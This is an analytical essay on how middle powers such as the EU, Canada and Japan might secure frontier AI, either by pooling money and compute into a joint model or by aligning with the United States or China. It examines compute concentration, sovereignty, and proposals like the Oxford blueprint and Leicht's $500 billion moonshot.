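# Middle powers and concentrated AI: building jointly or siding with a great power

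## Who holds advanced AI and what the other countries are choosing between

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot build almost all of them. The best Chinese models trail the American ones by some months. Other countries want frontier models for their hospitals, ministries, armies and businesses. They have to buy them from abroad, download them where the developer allows it, or find a way to make their own.

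Governments and researchers have proposed two main options for middle powers. Several countries could pool money, chips, researchers and purchasing power to build AI that they control together. Or each could side with a great power, usually the United States, and offer it something such as energy, capital, a market or a role in the chip supply chain in return for access to its AI. Many governments are trying some of both.

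### Who counts as a middle power

These countries are usually called middle powers, a term with no agreed definition. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, note that international-relations scholars variously define them by military and material strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral bodies, or what a state calls itself. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, defines a middle power as a country that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aims to influence how the technology develops. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* more narrowly counts only advanced economies that have kept their options open, among them Japan, India, Canada and much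 of Europe.

Schwab and colleagues sort countries by whether they are home to a frontier developer, meaning one that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in a Californian law. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere train general-purpose models, but both fall below that threshold on estimated computing power. The paper drops wealth as a criterion because it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, whose draft rules for AI providers are among the most demanding in its sample.

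That test suits the question here, which is whether a country can make the best AI or must get it from someone who can. It also groups together countries as different as the Netherlands, India and the United Arab Emirates, so advice that makes sense for one may be useless to another.

### The AI stack, layer by layer

An AI model depends on a long supply chain, known as the AI stack. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) identifies 14 layers and 137 positions that countries can occupy. Seven broader layers are enough to show who holds what: minerals, energy, chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications.

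China is stronger in refining minerals than in mining them. It processes most of the world's rare earths and nearly all of its gallium, a metal needed for some chips. No country dominates energy to the same degree. China reported 887 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024, up from 609 a year earlier, but the Gulf states have cheap fuel, and Canada, Sweden and Finland have cool climates that cut the cost of running a data centre. Chatham House thinks energy may give middle powers more leverage than any other ingredient of AI.

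A few middle powers are already indispensable to making AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading ones, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands. ASML is the world's only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography systems, which print the finest circuits. US export controls keep much of this technology from China, which greatly limits Chinese chip production. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, produces roughly 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia. That share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

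Data centres look less lopsided, at least by electrical capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps facilities building by building and estimates 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026 and over 24 in China, where published estimates had differed by a factor of 15. It estimates about 15 gigawatts in the rest of Asia and the Pacific, 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 2 in Latin America. Together, these regions have more data-centre capacity than China. This supports the case for pooling a little, but not much, because ordinary servers do little for AI and American companies own part of the total.

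Cloud companies rent out the computers inside these buildings. Chatham House describes most countries as almost entirely dependent on US providers for cloud computing, despite attempts at an alternative such as Europe's troubled Gaia-X project.

Access to a model depends largely on whether its developer publishes it. The strongest American models run only on computers that their developers or cloud partners control. Several Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and, with enough chips, run. Middle powers have used open-weight models to build models and applications for their own languages, such as Singapore's SEA-LION and Indonesia's Sahabat-AI. However, Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and middle-power developers are smaller still.

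### Compute and money

Researchers measure compute, the chips and data centres that train and run models, more often than any other AI resource. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford proposal for a jointly built model, puts the United States at about 75% of world AI compute, China at 15% and the European Union at 5%. Using customs records, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%. It also gives China about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, which is higher than its share of compute because the average Chinese chip is less powerful.

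The Chinese figures are the least certain. Federal Reserve (2026) staff, using earlier Epoch data, treat them as lower bounds because much of China's infrastructure is opaque. Smuggled chips add to the uncertainty. Epoch's median estimate is that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips (a common yardstick), about a third of China's total. Even if China's share were double the estimated 10%, the United States would lead by more than three to one.

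Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye counted the site's cooling units in satellite images, used their cooling capacity to estimate how much power the servers could draw, and inferred from Huawei's sales figures which chips were inside. Construction already under way will not close the gap, since Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* data sheet projects only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If China, with its own chip industry and abundant power, is this far behind, a middle power acting alone has little prospect of matching the American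 sites.

Ownership matters as well as location, because a data centre in Frankfurt or Mumbai may belong to Microsoft. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Even the leading laboratories depend on these companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of the compute they use.

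Spending is also concentrated in a few American companies. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had capital spending of about $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%*). They plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, including $220 billion by Amazon, according to a tally of company guidance at the end of October (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The EU has put €20 billion into its network of "AI Factories", and South Korea announced a $75 billion sovereign AI investment in June 2025. Together, these two programmes amount to less than half of what Amazon plans to spend in one year. The comparison overstates the cost of entry, because the American spending also covers warehouses, search and advertising, and compute rented to customers. A coalition that wanted one good model would not need to match the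 total.

### Legal sovereignty and practical control

Dozens of governments now have a strategy for "sovereign AI". Chatham House defines this as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests, a definition so loose that almost any government could claim to meet it. A stricter definition would be AI that a state can use and control without another state's permission, which hardly any state could fully achieve. South Korea's lead strategist has called for "full-stack" sovereignty, with no critical part in foreign hands, but Chatham House concludes that complete self-sufficiency is out of reach even for the United States and China. A realistic version of the strict definition therefore covers only the layers that a government judges vital.

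Discussions of sovereignty also tend to conflate legal sovereignty with practical control, though a state can have one without the other. A state has legal sovereignty when it has the right to make and enforce the rules, such as by licensing, taxing and inspecting data centres on its soil or setting conditions for selling AI to its citizens. It has practical control when it can keep a system running, and alter it, even if a foreign company or government objects.

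The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel US-headquartered companies to hand over data they store abroad. An American court could therefore reach a Canadian hospital's records that such a company stores in Canada, under Canadian law. A Canadian government white paper warned of this in November 2025, according to Chatham House. Access to AI models is just as exposed to US government action. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that the US Commerce Department had used export controls that June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

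Liu and Turobov point out that a government does not necessarily control the parts of the AI supply chain that its country's firms hold or that are located on its territory. They found that Swiss-headquartered firms hold nine positions in the supply chain while Switzerland hosts one, and that Vietnamese firms hold one while Vietnam hosts four. A domestic company can also be sold to a foreign one. Google has owned DeepMind, Britain's best-known AI laboratory, since 2014, and Chatham House calls the sale a major strategic loss.

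A government can also have practical control of a model it did not build. If it downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on chips it already owns, nobody else can switch it off, but the government has no claim on the next version.

### Four strategies, and how they reduce to two

Abecassis and colleagues describe middle powers as choosing between dependency and weakness. Adopting American or Chinese AI exposes a country to data theft, restricted service, worse terms and being denied the best capabilities, while holding back to avoid these risks may leave it behind in productivity, science and military strength. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match either great power across the AI stack but should not cut themselves off from valuable partnerships.

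Chatham House offers four intermediate strategies. A country can specialise in one or two links of the supply chain until others cannot do without it, as the Netherlands has with ASML. It can align, committing itself to one great power's technology in exchange for guaranteed access. The main example is the United Arab Emirates, which used its capital and energy to become the first foreign host of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. It can share, building joint infrastructure, adopting common rules and bargaining collectively with other countries on the EU model. Or it can hedge, assembling its AI from several foreign suppliers and building its own only where independence is essential. Chatham House says none of the four guarantees full sovereignty.

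The four options offer two basic answers to where a country will get its best AI, plus mixtures of the two. A country can share, which means pooling resources with others, or align with a great power. Specialising does not supply AI by itself, because a lithography monopoly gives a country bargaining power but cannot write software or diagnose patients. The country can contribute its speciality to a coalition or, as Chatham House recommends, trade it to a foreign developer for access to models.

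Hedging combines these approaches, though Chatham House uses the word broadly. Its leading example is Japan, which buys Nvidia chips, rents American cloud services and invests in its own Japanese-language models. That description includes no Chinese technology, so it looks more like siding with the United States while keeping a domestic fallback. In the stricter sense, hedging means keeping workable ties to both great powers, so that a country cut off by one can still get AI from the other. Saudi Arabia comes closer to this, with large American deals and a government cloud in which Huawei plays a considerable part.

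### Balancing, bandwagoning and the risks of an ally

International-relations theorists call these moves balancing, in which states build up their own strength or combine against the most powerful state, and bandwagoning, in which they join it. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), expected states mostly to balance, because the strongest state is best able to threaten the others. Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats, which depend on distance and intentions as well as power, and that weak states without available allies are the most likely to bandwagon. Randall Schweller replied in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) that states often join the stronger side because they can gain from it, as the United Arab Emirates appears to have done in its deal.

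Pooling is a form of balancing, and siding is roughly bandwagoning, though the second label depends on whom a country fears. Japan's reliance on American AI is bandwagoning if the worry is American dominance of the technology, but part of a balancing alliance if the worry is China. Much of the disagreement between advocates of pooling and advocates of siding probably starts with whom they fear. Evelyn Goh's *Meeting the China Challenge* (2005), a study of Southeast Asia, gives the usual account of hedging, as a set of policies for states that cannot settle on balancing, bandwagoning or neutrality and that cultivate a middle position to put off the choice.

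A country that sides with a great power faces two risks that Glenn Snyder described in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). Its partner may fail to help when needed (abandonment), or may drag it into a quarrel over interests it does not share (entrapment). Reducing one risk tends to increase the other, because a country that commits itself more firmly to keep its partner loyal has less freedom to stay out of the partner's fights.

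The same trade-off appears in AI. Abandonment would mean a cut in access or a sharp rise in its price. Entrapment would mean pressure to remove Chinese equipment, adopt the patron's standards or join its export controls. A country that draws closer to Washington to secure its supply, for instance through Pax Silica, the American-led grouping on AI supply chains, can expect more of this pressure. Snyder thought the dilemma was milder in a world of two superpowers, because each would defend its allies for its own reasons. This argument applies poorly to AI, because the United States had its own interest in keeping Soviet troops out of West Germany, but its interest in making sure Portugal gets the newest model is much less obvious.

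### Carney at Davos

The best-known political case for combining is the speech that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, gave at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. The transcript, Carney (2026), in *Davos 2026*, mentions AI only twice. Carney lists it among the sectors in which Canada is speeding up a trillion dollars of investment, and he says that Canada is working with like-minded democracies on AI so as not to be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers". Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest data centres, so Carney is treating dependence on a government and dependence on a corporation as parts of one problem.

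Carney's broader argument was that middle powers compete with each other to be the most accommodating when each negotiates with a hegemon alone. "When we only negotiate bilaterally with a hegemon, we negotiate from weakness," he said. He proposed a different coalition for each issue, such as buyers' clubs for critical minerals, because he reasoned that shared investment in resilience costs less than every country building its own fortress. He did not propose a joint AI model or say which democracies he had in mind. He also did not advise countries to stay away from the great powers, and in the same speech he listed a new strategic partnership with China among Canada's recent successes.

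## The case for building a frontier model jointly

Several groups of researchers go further than Carney and think that a coalition of middle powers should build a frontier model of its own. Their argument has four steps:

1. Frontier AI gives those who have it a decisive economic and military advantage.
2. Its owners may withhold it from everyone else.
3. No middle power can build it alone.
4. Middle powers that want to be sure of having it must therefore build it together.

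Anton Leicht's *The Moonshot*, published within days of the US action against Anthropic's models in June 2026, makes the starkest version of this argument. Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. He writes that nobody contests the logic and that critics dispute only the premises. This is not quite right, because the conclusion also depends on a coalition being able to build a frontier model, which does not follow from each member being unable to build one alone.

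### Which premises critics reject

Critics most often reject the claim that frontier AI is decisive. Leicht asks readers to suppose that frontier systems become powerful enough to threaten the state's monopoly on violence, and he thinks the evidence increasingly points that way. He was more cautious about the economics in an interview with Tom Reed recorded on 19 June 2026. If European firms learn of a new material a few months after American firms do, but a factory needs 24 months to start producing it, the delay hardly matters. It would matter much more if AI also sped up manufacturing and testing. The leader could then build a product, test it, feed the results back into the model and start again before the follower finished its first round.

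Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues against the premise on the grounds that open-weight models limit what frontier developers can charge. The most used Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million output tokens (the fragments of text a model produces), while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. This competition leaves most of the new value with users. The economist Cristina Caffarra also rejects the idea that frontier models are the core of all value, in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026). The price argument is a good reason to buy AI rather than build it as long as suppliers are willing to sell, but it is less reassuring to a government that fears they will refuse or that worries about military uses.

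A third view is that the premise may become true or false depending on how the technology develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes four possible worlds, based on the speed of progress and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. The case for a joint model is strongest where progress is fast and the gap is large, because the United States would then have the motive and the means to restrict access. Even there, the paper advises some middle powers to find a place in the AI supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off.

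Since June 2026, few deny that the United States can withhold its models. Critics doubt that it would withhold them for long, or think that middle powers could bargain for access. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* treats turning to China as the only sensible alternative if the United States refuses access. On that view, a country loses frontier AI completely only if both great powers withhold it.

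Hardly anyone disputes that a middle power would fail to build a frontier model alone. Abecassis and colleagues, in their Oxford blueprint, think very few could afford a frontier programme even with something like a wartime economy. Brookings agrees, and proposes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others instead use binding, reciprocal public procurement to give their own suppliers a large enough market.

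### The Oxford blueprint

The blueprint's economic case for pooling is that a model for ten countries costs about as much to train as a model for one. If the ten countries each trained their own, they would together pay about ten times as much. The cost of running a model does rise with the number of people using it, but each country can pay for its own use.

Abecassis and colleagues address "AI bridge powers" without listing founding members. These are countries with many researchers and substantial data and compute, but without the scale to sustain frontier development alone. They would set up a partnership with a few core facilities, fewer than one per member, because good researchers need to work near one another. Appointed leaders would run it with operational autonomy, overseen by member states, to avoid the slow search for consensus that has held back some earlier international projects.

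The blueprint's funding model is based on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, whose members contribute in proportion to their means. A country could contribute money, compute, data or staff, and its licensing rights and access could grow with its contribution. Others could join as research partners without the full obligations of founders. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally for members or publish them, though the blueprint assumes licensing for illustration. It also notes that AI developers rely on trade secrets more than patents, so members would need an agreement on sharing secrets they developed together. CERN offers little guidance on such an agreement because it publishes its results.

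The blueprint's argument that the project is feasible is weaker. It cites Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 AI chips, and five "Gigafactories" that the EU then planned, each with more than 100,000 chips by 2027. But its own chart, based on Epoch AI data for October 2025, shows the G7 countries other than the United States with the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. Nearly all the extra capacity would have to come from American chips, and the plan assumes that these will remain available to buy.

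Its figures on talent also need careful reading. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. By that criterion, a researcher born in Britain counts even after spending a whole career in California. High citation counts can also come from influential old papers, so they don't show that a researcher knows how to train current models. A coalition could plausibly approach these 87 people, but nobody knows how many would join.

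In the blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues project costs by extrapolating past growth rates. The cost of the most expensive training run would rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the largest cluster of chips from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They warn that this method is unreliable and cite much higher forecasts, including one by Anthropic's chief executive of $5–10 billion for a single run by 2026. They also note that a leading developer may carry out several such projects in a year. They do not add these costs up into a total budget for the partnership.

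### "Airbus for AI"

Jacob Taylor of Brookings and Joshua Tan of the research organisation Metagov propose a more commercial body, named after Airbus, the aircraft maker that several European governments created to compete with American manufacturers. In a Taipei Times opinion article, they call for an international public-private lab that would pre-train a family of open-source models and give them away. Pre-training is the long and costly first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Post-training then shapes it for particular tasks. Taylor and Tan think that if firms such as Mistral and Cohere no longer had to pay for pre-training themselves, they could move up to 70% of that money to post-training, distribution and products.

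*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) describes the organisation in more detail. Each country would nominate a national entity, which might be a company such as Mistral, a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN or a regional alliance. These entities would join a Public AI Company that handled pre-training, shared compute, branding and the product itself, so customers would deal with one service instead of twenty. Each entity would then adapt the models to its own language and run them in local data centres. The proposal names ten possible participants, including Canada, Germany, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, but would start with a handful of laboratories. It rules out permanent national quotas for contributions and calls for a planned shutdown if the company misses its targets.

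It differs most from the blueprint in its attention to customers. Public laboratories in Sweden, Spain and Singapore have already built models, but Tan and colleagues say that few people use them. Even Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the French market in July 2025, when ChatGPT had about 80% of the world market. Tan and colleagues therefore propose starting with ten people, three months and about $150,000 of computing time, to show that laboratories can work together and that somebody wants the result. They reject starting with a $2 billion frontier model because they think the world already has enough decent open models.

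Cloud companies and public computing centres in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia have already pooled capacity to serve Apertus, an open-source Swiss model, to users around the world. In *AI Multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan suggest extending the approach over 36 months to pilot projects in green energy trade, valuing nature and monitoring biological threats. But serving a finished model is far easier than training a frontier one, because each centre can answer its share of the queries independently.

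Giving the models away also weakens the reason to join, because a country that contributes nothing gets the same model as one that contributes billions. Licensing the models, as in the blueprint, avoids this but makes the project less appealing to open-source developers, whom Tan and colleagues count on as allies.

### Leicht's moonshot

Leicht offers his much larger plan, the moonshot, as a fallback. He would prefer middle powers to bargain for access to American AI by making themselves useful to the companies that build it. In *The Race Worth Winning* (February 2026), Leicht and Ball argued that the race these countries can win is adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. The moonshot is for a world in which bargaining has failed and the best models matter as much as people fear. Leicht expects some readers to treat the moonshot essay as a plan and others to treat it as proof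 that the idea is absurd, and he thinks the plan is unlikely to happen.

**Membership.** He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. Europe has the money and industry but lacks a frontier developer and the compute to train a frontier model. Canada has researchers, and both Canada and Australia could host data centres. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts they would reliably join, because they have security ties to the United States and might get a better deal on their own. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access on slightly worse terms, without full voting rights. To keep members from leaving under American pressure, he wants each to hand over most of its share of the money, staff and infrastructure in advance, in a form it could not take back.

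The project would be a company organised like an American AI lab, because no other kind of organisation is known to produce frontier models. A small group of founders would run it, with staff in several cities. Leicht thinks top researchers regard Mistral, Cohere and similar firms as failures, so the project would buy their useful parts but would not build on their management or brands. Most of the engineers would come from the American labs and bring their former employers' methods, in what he calls "somewhat legal industrial espionage". He warns that this route is closing as the labs restrict what each employee knows.

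Each member would appoint a "project czar", a senior politician of roughly ministerial rank with a team of AI specialists. The czars would explain the project to their governments, tell the project's staff their governments' firm limits, and stay out of the technical work. This protects the researchers from interference by officials, but it leaves open who decides when members disagree about, say, military use. The governments would be paying for almost everything, so they will want to know that before they sign.

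National treasuries would bear most of the risk and own the company in return. If it succeeded, they could sell part of it to private investors. A country that withdrew early would lose its stake, which would give members another reason to stay.

Leicht expects a first model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first data centres opening. A true frontier model might follow about two years after launch. He thinks it would help for only about three months before the frontier moved again, so the company would soon need paying customers. The first would be coalition governments and firms with high security needs, and rules might push other businesses to use the model too.

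### The $500 billion budget

Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years. He says he is not an expert on chips or data centres and that his numbers may be far off, though he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude.

| Item | $ billion | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 275–300 | About 3 million chips and secure data centres |
| Measures against domestic backlash | 80 | Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and people who lose out |
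| Staff | 65 | Founders, researchers, engineers and the shares they give up |
| Rented compute | 25 | Capacity to use before the data centres open |
| Buying existing firms | 25 | Roughly half the middle powers' AI sector |
| Energy and grid | 13 | $3 billion for electricity, $10 billion for grid and power plants |
| Foreign coding agents | 3 | AI programmers from American labs for 18 months |
| **Total** | **486–511** | |

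The items add up to roughly $500 billion, more than 60% of it for owned and rented compute. Leicht based the figure of 3 million chips on the compute that one major American lab has already scheduled, not on the needs of a particular model. He assumed that the project would need about as much in total, with less for serving customers and perhaps more for research. The chips are Nvidia's Blackwell class, the generation after the H100. His figure of 5–6 gigawatts works out to 1.7–2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, and the cost works out to $92,000–$100,000 per chip, including its place in a data centre.

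The power demand is more than a third of the 14 gigawatts of data-centre capacity that Everlyn and colleagues expect across Europe, the Middle East and Africa by the end of 2026. Even if a Blackwell chip were no better than an H100, the chips would provide at least 38 times the compute that the Oxford blueprint's chart shows for the G7 without the United States.

Leicht's estimate is also far more than the $20.6 billion cluster in the blueprint's projection for 2028, because it covers four years of trying to keep up rather than one cluster. He thinks the low figures people quote for Chinese models are misleading for a similar reason, since they cover only the final training run. A developer also needs compute for experiments, post-training and the AI agents that write much of its code.

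Some of Leicht's smaller cost figures are inconsistent or look low. His staff costs add up to $62.5 billion, not $65 billion: $2.5 billion for founders, $10 billion for senior researchers, $40 billion for other staff and $10 billion to compensate recruits for shares they forfeit. The 150 senior researchers he describes, paid $5–8 million a year, would cost $3–5 billion over four years, not $10 billion. The $3 billion for electricity also looks low. At full load, 5.5 gigawatts of data centres would use about 48 terawatt-hours a year, so $3 billion would cover one year at around $62 per megawatt-hour.

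None of this changes the total much, but a 20% error in the compute estimate would add or remove $55–60 billion. The omissions may matter more. The budget is closer to the cost of reaching the frontier than of staying there, since it includes little compute for serving the public and businesses, and nothing for the cost of American retaliation or the subsidies that Leicht expects the company to need after launch.

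At $125 billion a year, the project would cost roughly half a percent of the combined annual output of the EU, Canada and Australia, and a little over half of what Amazon alone plans to invest in 2026. Leicht compares it to the special debt packages that Germany has taken on before. The members have the money, but he told Reed that probably no treasury in the world would happily buy its share today. The project has no clear market for its model, and both Washington and the members' own voters could stop it.

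Leicht sets aside $80 billion to deal with domestic backlash from voters, and calls it in effect "a package of bribes". This is probably the hardest number to check, because it depends on how angry people become about AI over the next four years.

### Are half measures useless?

Leicht thinks that spending $50 billion instead of $500 billion could buy a fast follower, a developer that stays roughly the same amount of time behind the frontier at lower cost, but that this would solve the wrong problem. If the United States withholds its best models and these prove decisive, a second-best model will not protect anyone. Followers would also find it harder to keep up, because they learn partly by studying frontier models and training on their outputs. If the United States keeps selling its models, importing them is cheaper than building a follower.

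Abecassis and colleagues think an attempt can be worth making even if it doesn't reach the frontier. They expect even an unsuccessful partnership to bring researchers home, build good datasets and leave governments better at using AI. They accept, however, that only a model competitive with the frontier would free members from the choice between dependence and weakness. The dispute is therefore over whether these other benefits justify the spending, which is hard to settle because the plan has no budget.

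Leicht also overlooks cases where a great power cuts off access only temporarily or only for some uses. Washington lifted the June restrictions in less than three weeks, according to Lawfare's account, and a country with a decent model of its own could have kept public services running in the meantime. Leicht grants that follower models are useful for sensitive data and for work that does not need the best model, and that they slightly weaken American bargaining power. He would encourage them through ordinary economic policy. His argument succeeds against presenting a cheap national model as protection from the worst case, but it is much weaker against building one as a backup for short interruptions.

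Guy Ward-Jackson, in *The Future's Not Set*, calls Leicht's essay the best thing written on sovereign AI but worries that it will persuade governments to do nothing. He suggests that before attempting the moonshot, middle powers form the same coalition and use it to bargain, combining their hold over inputs such as Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory chips in return for access to American frontier models. If that works, they save $500 billion. If the United States splits off the members one by one, they learn that the moonshot would have failed too, without having paid for it. If the bargain works only for a time, the coalition will already exist when they need to build.

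Ward-Jackson is right that both plans depend on the same coalition holding together, and it makes sense to test this before spending the money. His sequence would take longer, though, and Leicht expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. A successful bargain could also remove the urgency that might have made governments pay for a model. Still, countries that could not agree to threaten a delay in chipmaking exports would be unlikely to agree on a joint debt of $500 billion. Ward-Jackson's more basic objection is that AI may split into many specialised models and kinds of hardware, which would make it a mistake to bet everything on one general model.

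### The hope for a cheaper technical route

All these costs are for reaching the frontier by training on enormous numbers of chips, which some proposals aim to avoid. The Oxford blueprint proposes that the partnership bet on algorithmic advances that do not require matching American scale, particularly in reasoning and reliability. It cites DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. Yoshua Bengio, who helped write it, also founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that is looking for a safer alternative to current AI systems.

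The EU has started to fund research of this kind. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and a start in the second quarter of 2027. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) reports that the lab will study new designs such as world models, which learn to predict how a physical scene will change, and will have 100 million chip-hours a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, or 0.4%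 of the number in Leicht's plan.

This may be worth funding as research, but it is unlikely to reach the frontier. Leicht, writing before the launch, agreed that such bets belong in a broad portfolio but pointed out that if a radically better method exists, the American labs are more likely to find it, since they have more researchers and far more chips for experiments. DeepSeek and Mistral are not counterexamples, because by the blueprint's own description their models performed below the frontier, and they improved on the usual method without replacing it.

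A more modest hope is to link many smaller data centres. The AI Alliance, a consortium founded by IBM and Meta, is testing whether institutions can share frontier-scale development across a global network. Its project includes Apertus, India's BharatGen and AI Singapore. About 30 researchers and institutional representatives met in Paris in May to plan it, according to AI Productivity's *AI Alliance Launches Project Tapestry to Build Frontier AI Through Global Coalition*. If this works, a coalition could use chips where its members already have them and would not have to argue over who hosts the main site. It would still need just as many chips, and, according to the Oxford blueprint, concentrated compute will probably keep some advantage in performance.

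Even a breakthrough might not help its discoverers for long. EFAI is an open research lab, so American companies could read about a better method and apply it with hundreds of times as many chips. A coalition could keep the method secret, but it would give up the openness that attracts many academic researchers. A published method would close the gap only if it needed so little compute that adding more no longer made a model much better.

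## The case for pooling resources below the frontier

A coalition can also aim for less than a frontier model. Some researchers advise middle powers to share only the parts of AI that cost too much for one country and to keep the rest under national control. Members would still buy American chips and models, but they would want enough capacity of their own that no foreign company or government could dictate terms to them.

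### Modular sovereignty

Brookings calls its version of the idea "modular sovereignty". A country keeps control of the layers of the AI stack it considers strategic, or at least a choice of suppliers for them, and accepts dependence in the others. Participating countries would pool what needs scale: large training runs, some research on foundation models (general models that others adapt for particular uses), compute, testing, energy investment and carefully governed datasets. Each country would keep control of its own applications and language versions, and of how its hospitals, railways and ministries use them.

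Much of the bargaining power would come from portability, the ability to move data and software from one supplier to another. A ministry that needs three years to switch suppliers probably has to accept a price rise that it could refuse if switching took a month. Portability also costs little compared with the rest of the programme, since it depends more on contracts and technical standards than on chips.

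As in the Oxford blueprint, a country's rights would grow with its contribution, but here energy and purchase commitments could also count. Members would approve large allocations by supermajority, so no single member could block them, and specialists would make technical decisions. Members could still sign their own deals with American or Chinese companies, as long as those deals did not divert shared assets or weaken the coalition's security.

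Brookings estimates that a credible programme would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, in the same range as Leicht's $500 billion. The money would pay for electricity, chip production and the refitting of industry as well as models, and a coalition could spend it in stages. But Brookings concedes that the most plausible European and national funds could supply only tens of billions. It suggests a joint EU bond, though changes to the EU's long-term budget need every member's consent, and repayment of the EU's pandemic borrowing begins in 2028.

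### Industrial AI in regulated sectors

Brookings would focus the effort on physical and industrial AI, the systems that run robots, vehicles, production lines and infrastructure. American companies dominate general-purpose AI, and cheap Chinese open-weight models leave little room to sell another chatbot. American products are less entrenched in factories, and manufacturers in Japan, South Korea and Europe hold years of their own machine data, which nobody can copy from the internet.

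Rival companies could train a shared model on this data without handing it over. In federated training, each factory trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a central operator, which combines them and returns an improved model to every factory. However, researchers have shown that these changes can sometimes reveal part of the raw data.

China is the main obstacle. It installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and had about 2 million in operation, about 4.5 times as many as Japan. Brookings concludes that middle powers would lose if they competed on price. It therefore narrows the target to hospitals, electricity and water networks, railways, ports, telecommunications and defence maintenance, where buyers care who operates the system and under whose laws. For example, a regulator may refuse to let a Chinese company's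 controller run a power grid, however little it costs.

This argument works better against Chinese suppliers than against American ones. Many of the same regulators already accept American cloud services, so a middle-power supplier would have to offer a better product or convince buyers that American supply is unreliable. Competing mainly with Chinese suppliers also means a smaller market, which makes it harder to recover the cost of large shared training runs.

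### Joint procurement

EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on services, construction work and supplies. The EU and its member states are offering up to €10 billion, about 0.5% of that annual spending, for AI gigafactories, the large data centres in which Europe hopes to train advanced models.

Brookings wants governments to use this purchasing to create a market for their own suppliers. The process would go roughly as follows:

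1. Participating governments choose categories, such as critical infrastructure, telecommunications, defence and robotics.
2. They commit a defined share of their purchasing in each category for a set period.
3. They open these tenders to one another's companies, so that a Korean supplier can bid in Germany and a French one in Japan.
4. Suppliers borrow against the contracts and invest before a wider market exists.
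5. Early use produces operating data, which suppliers use to improve their products.

The commitments have to be binding because a bank will lend against a signed contract, but not against a minister's speech about sovereignty.

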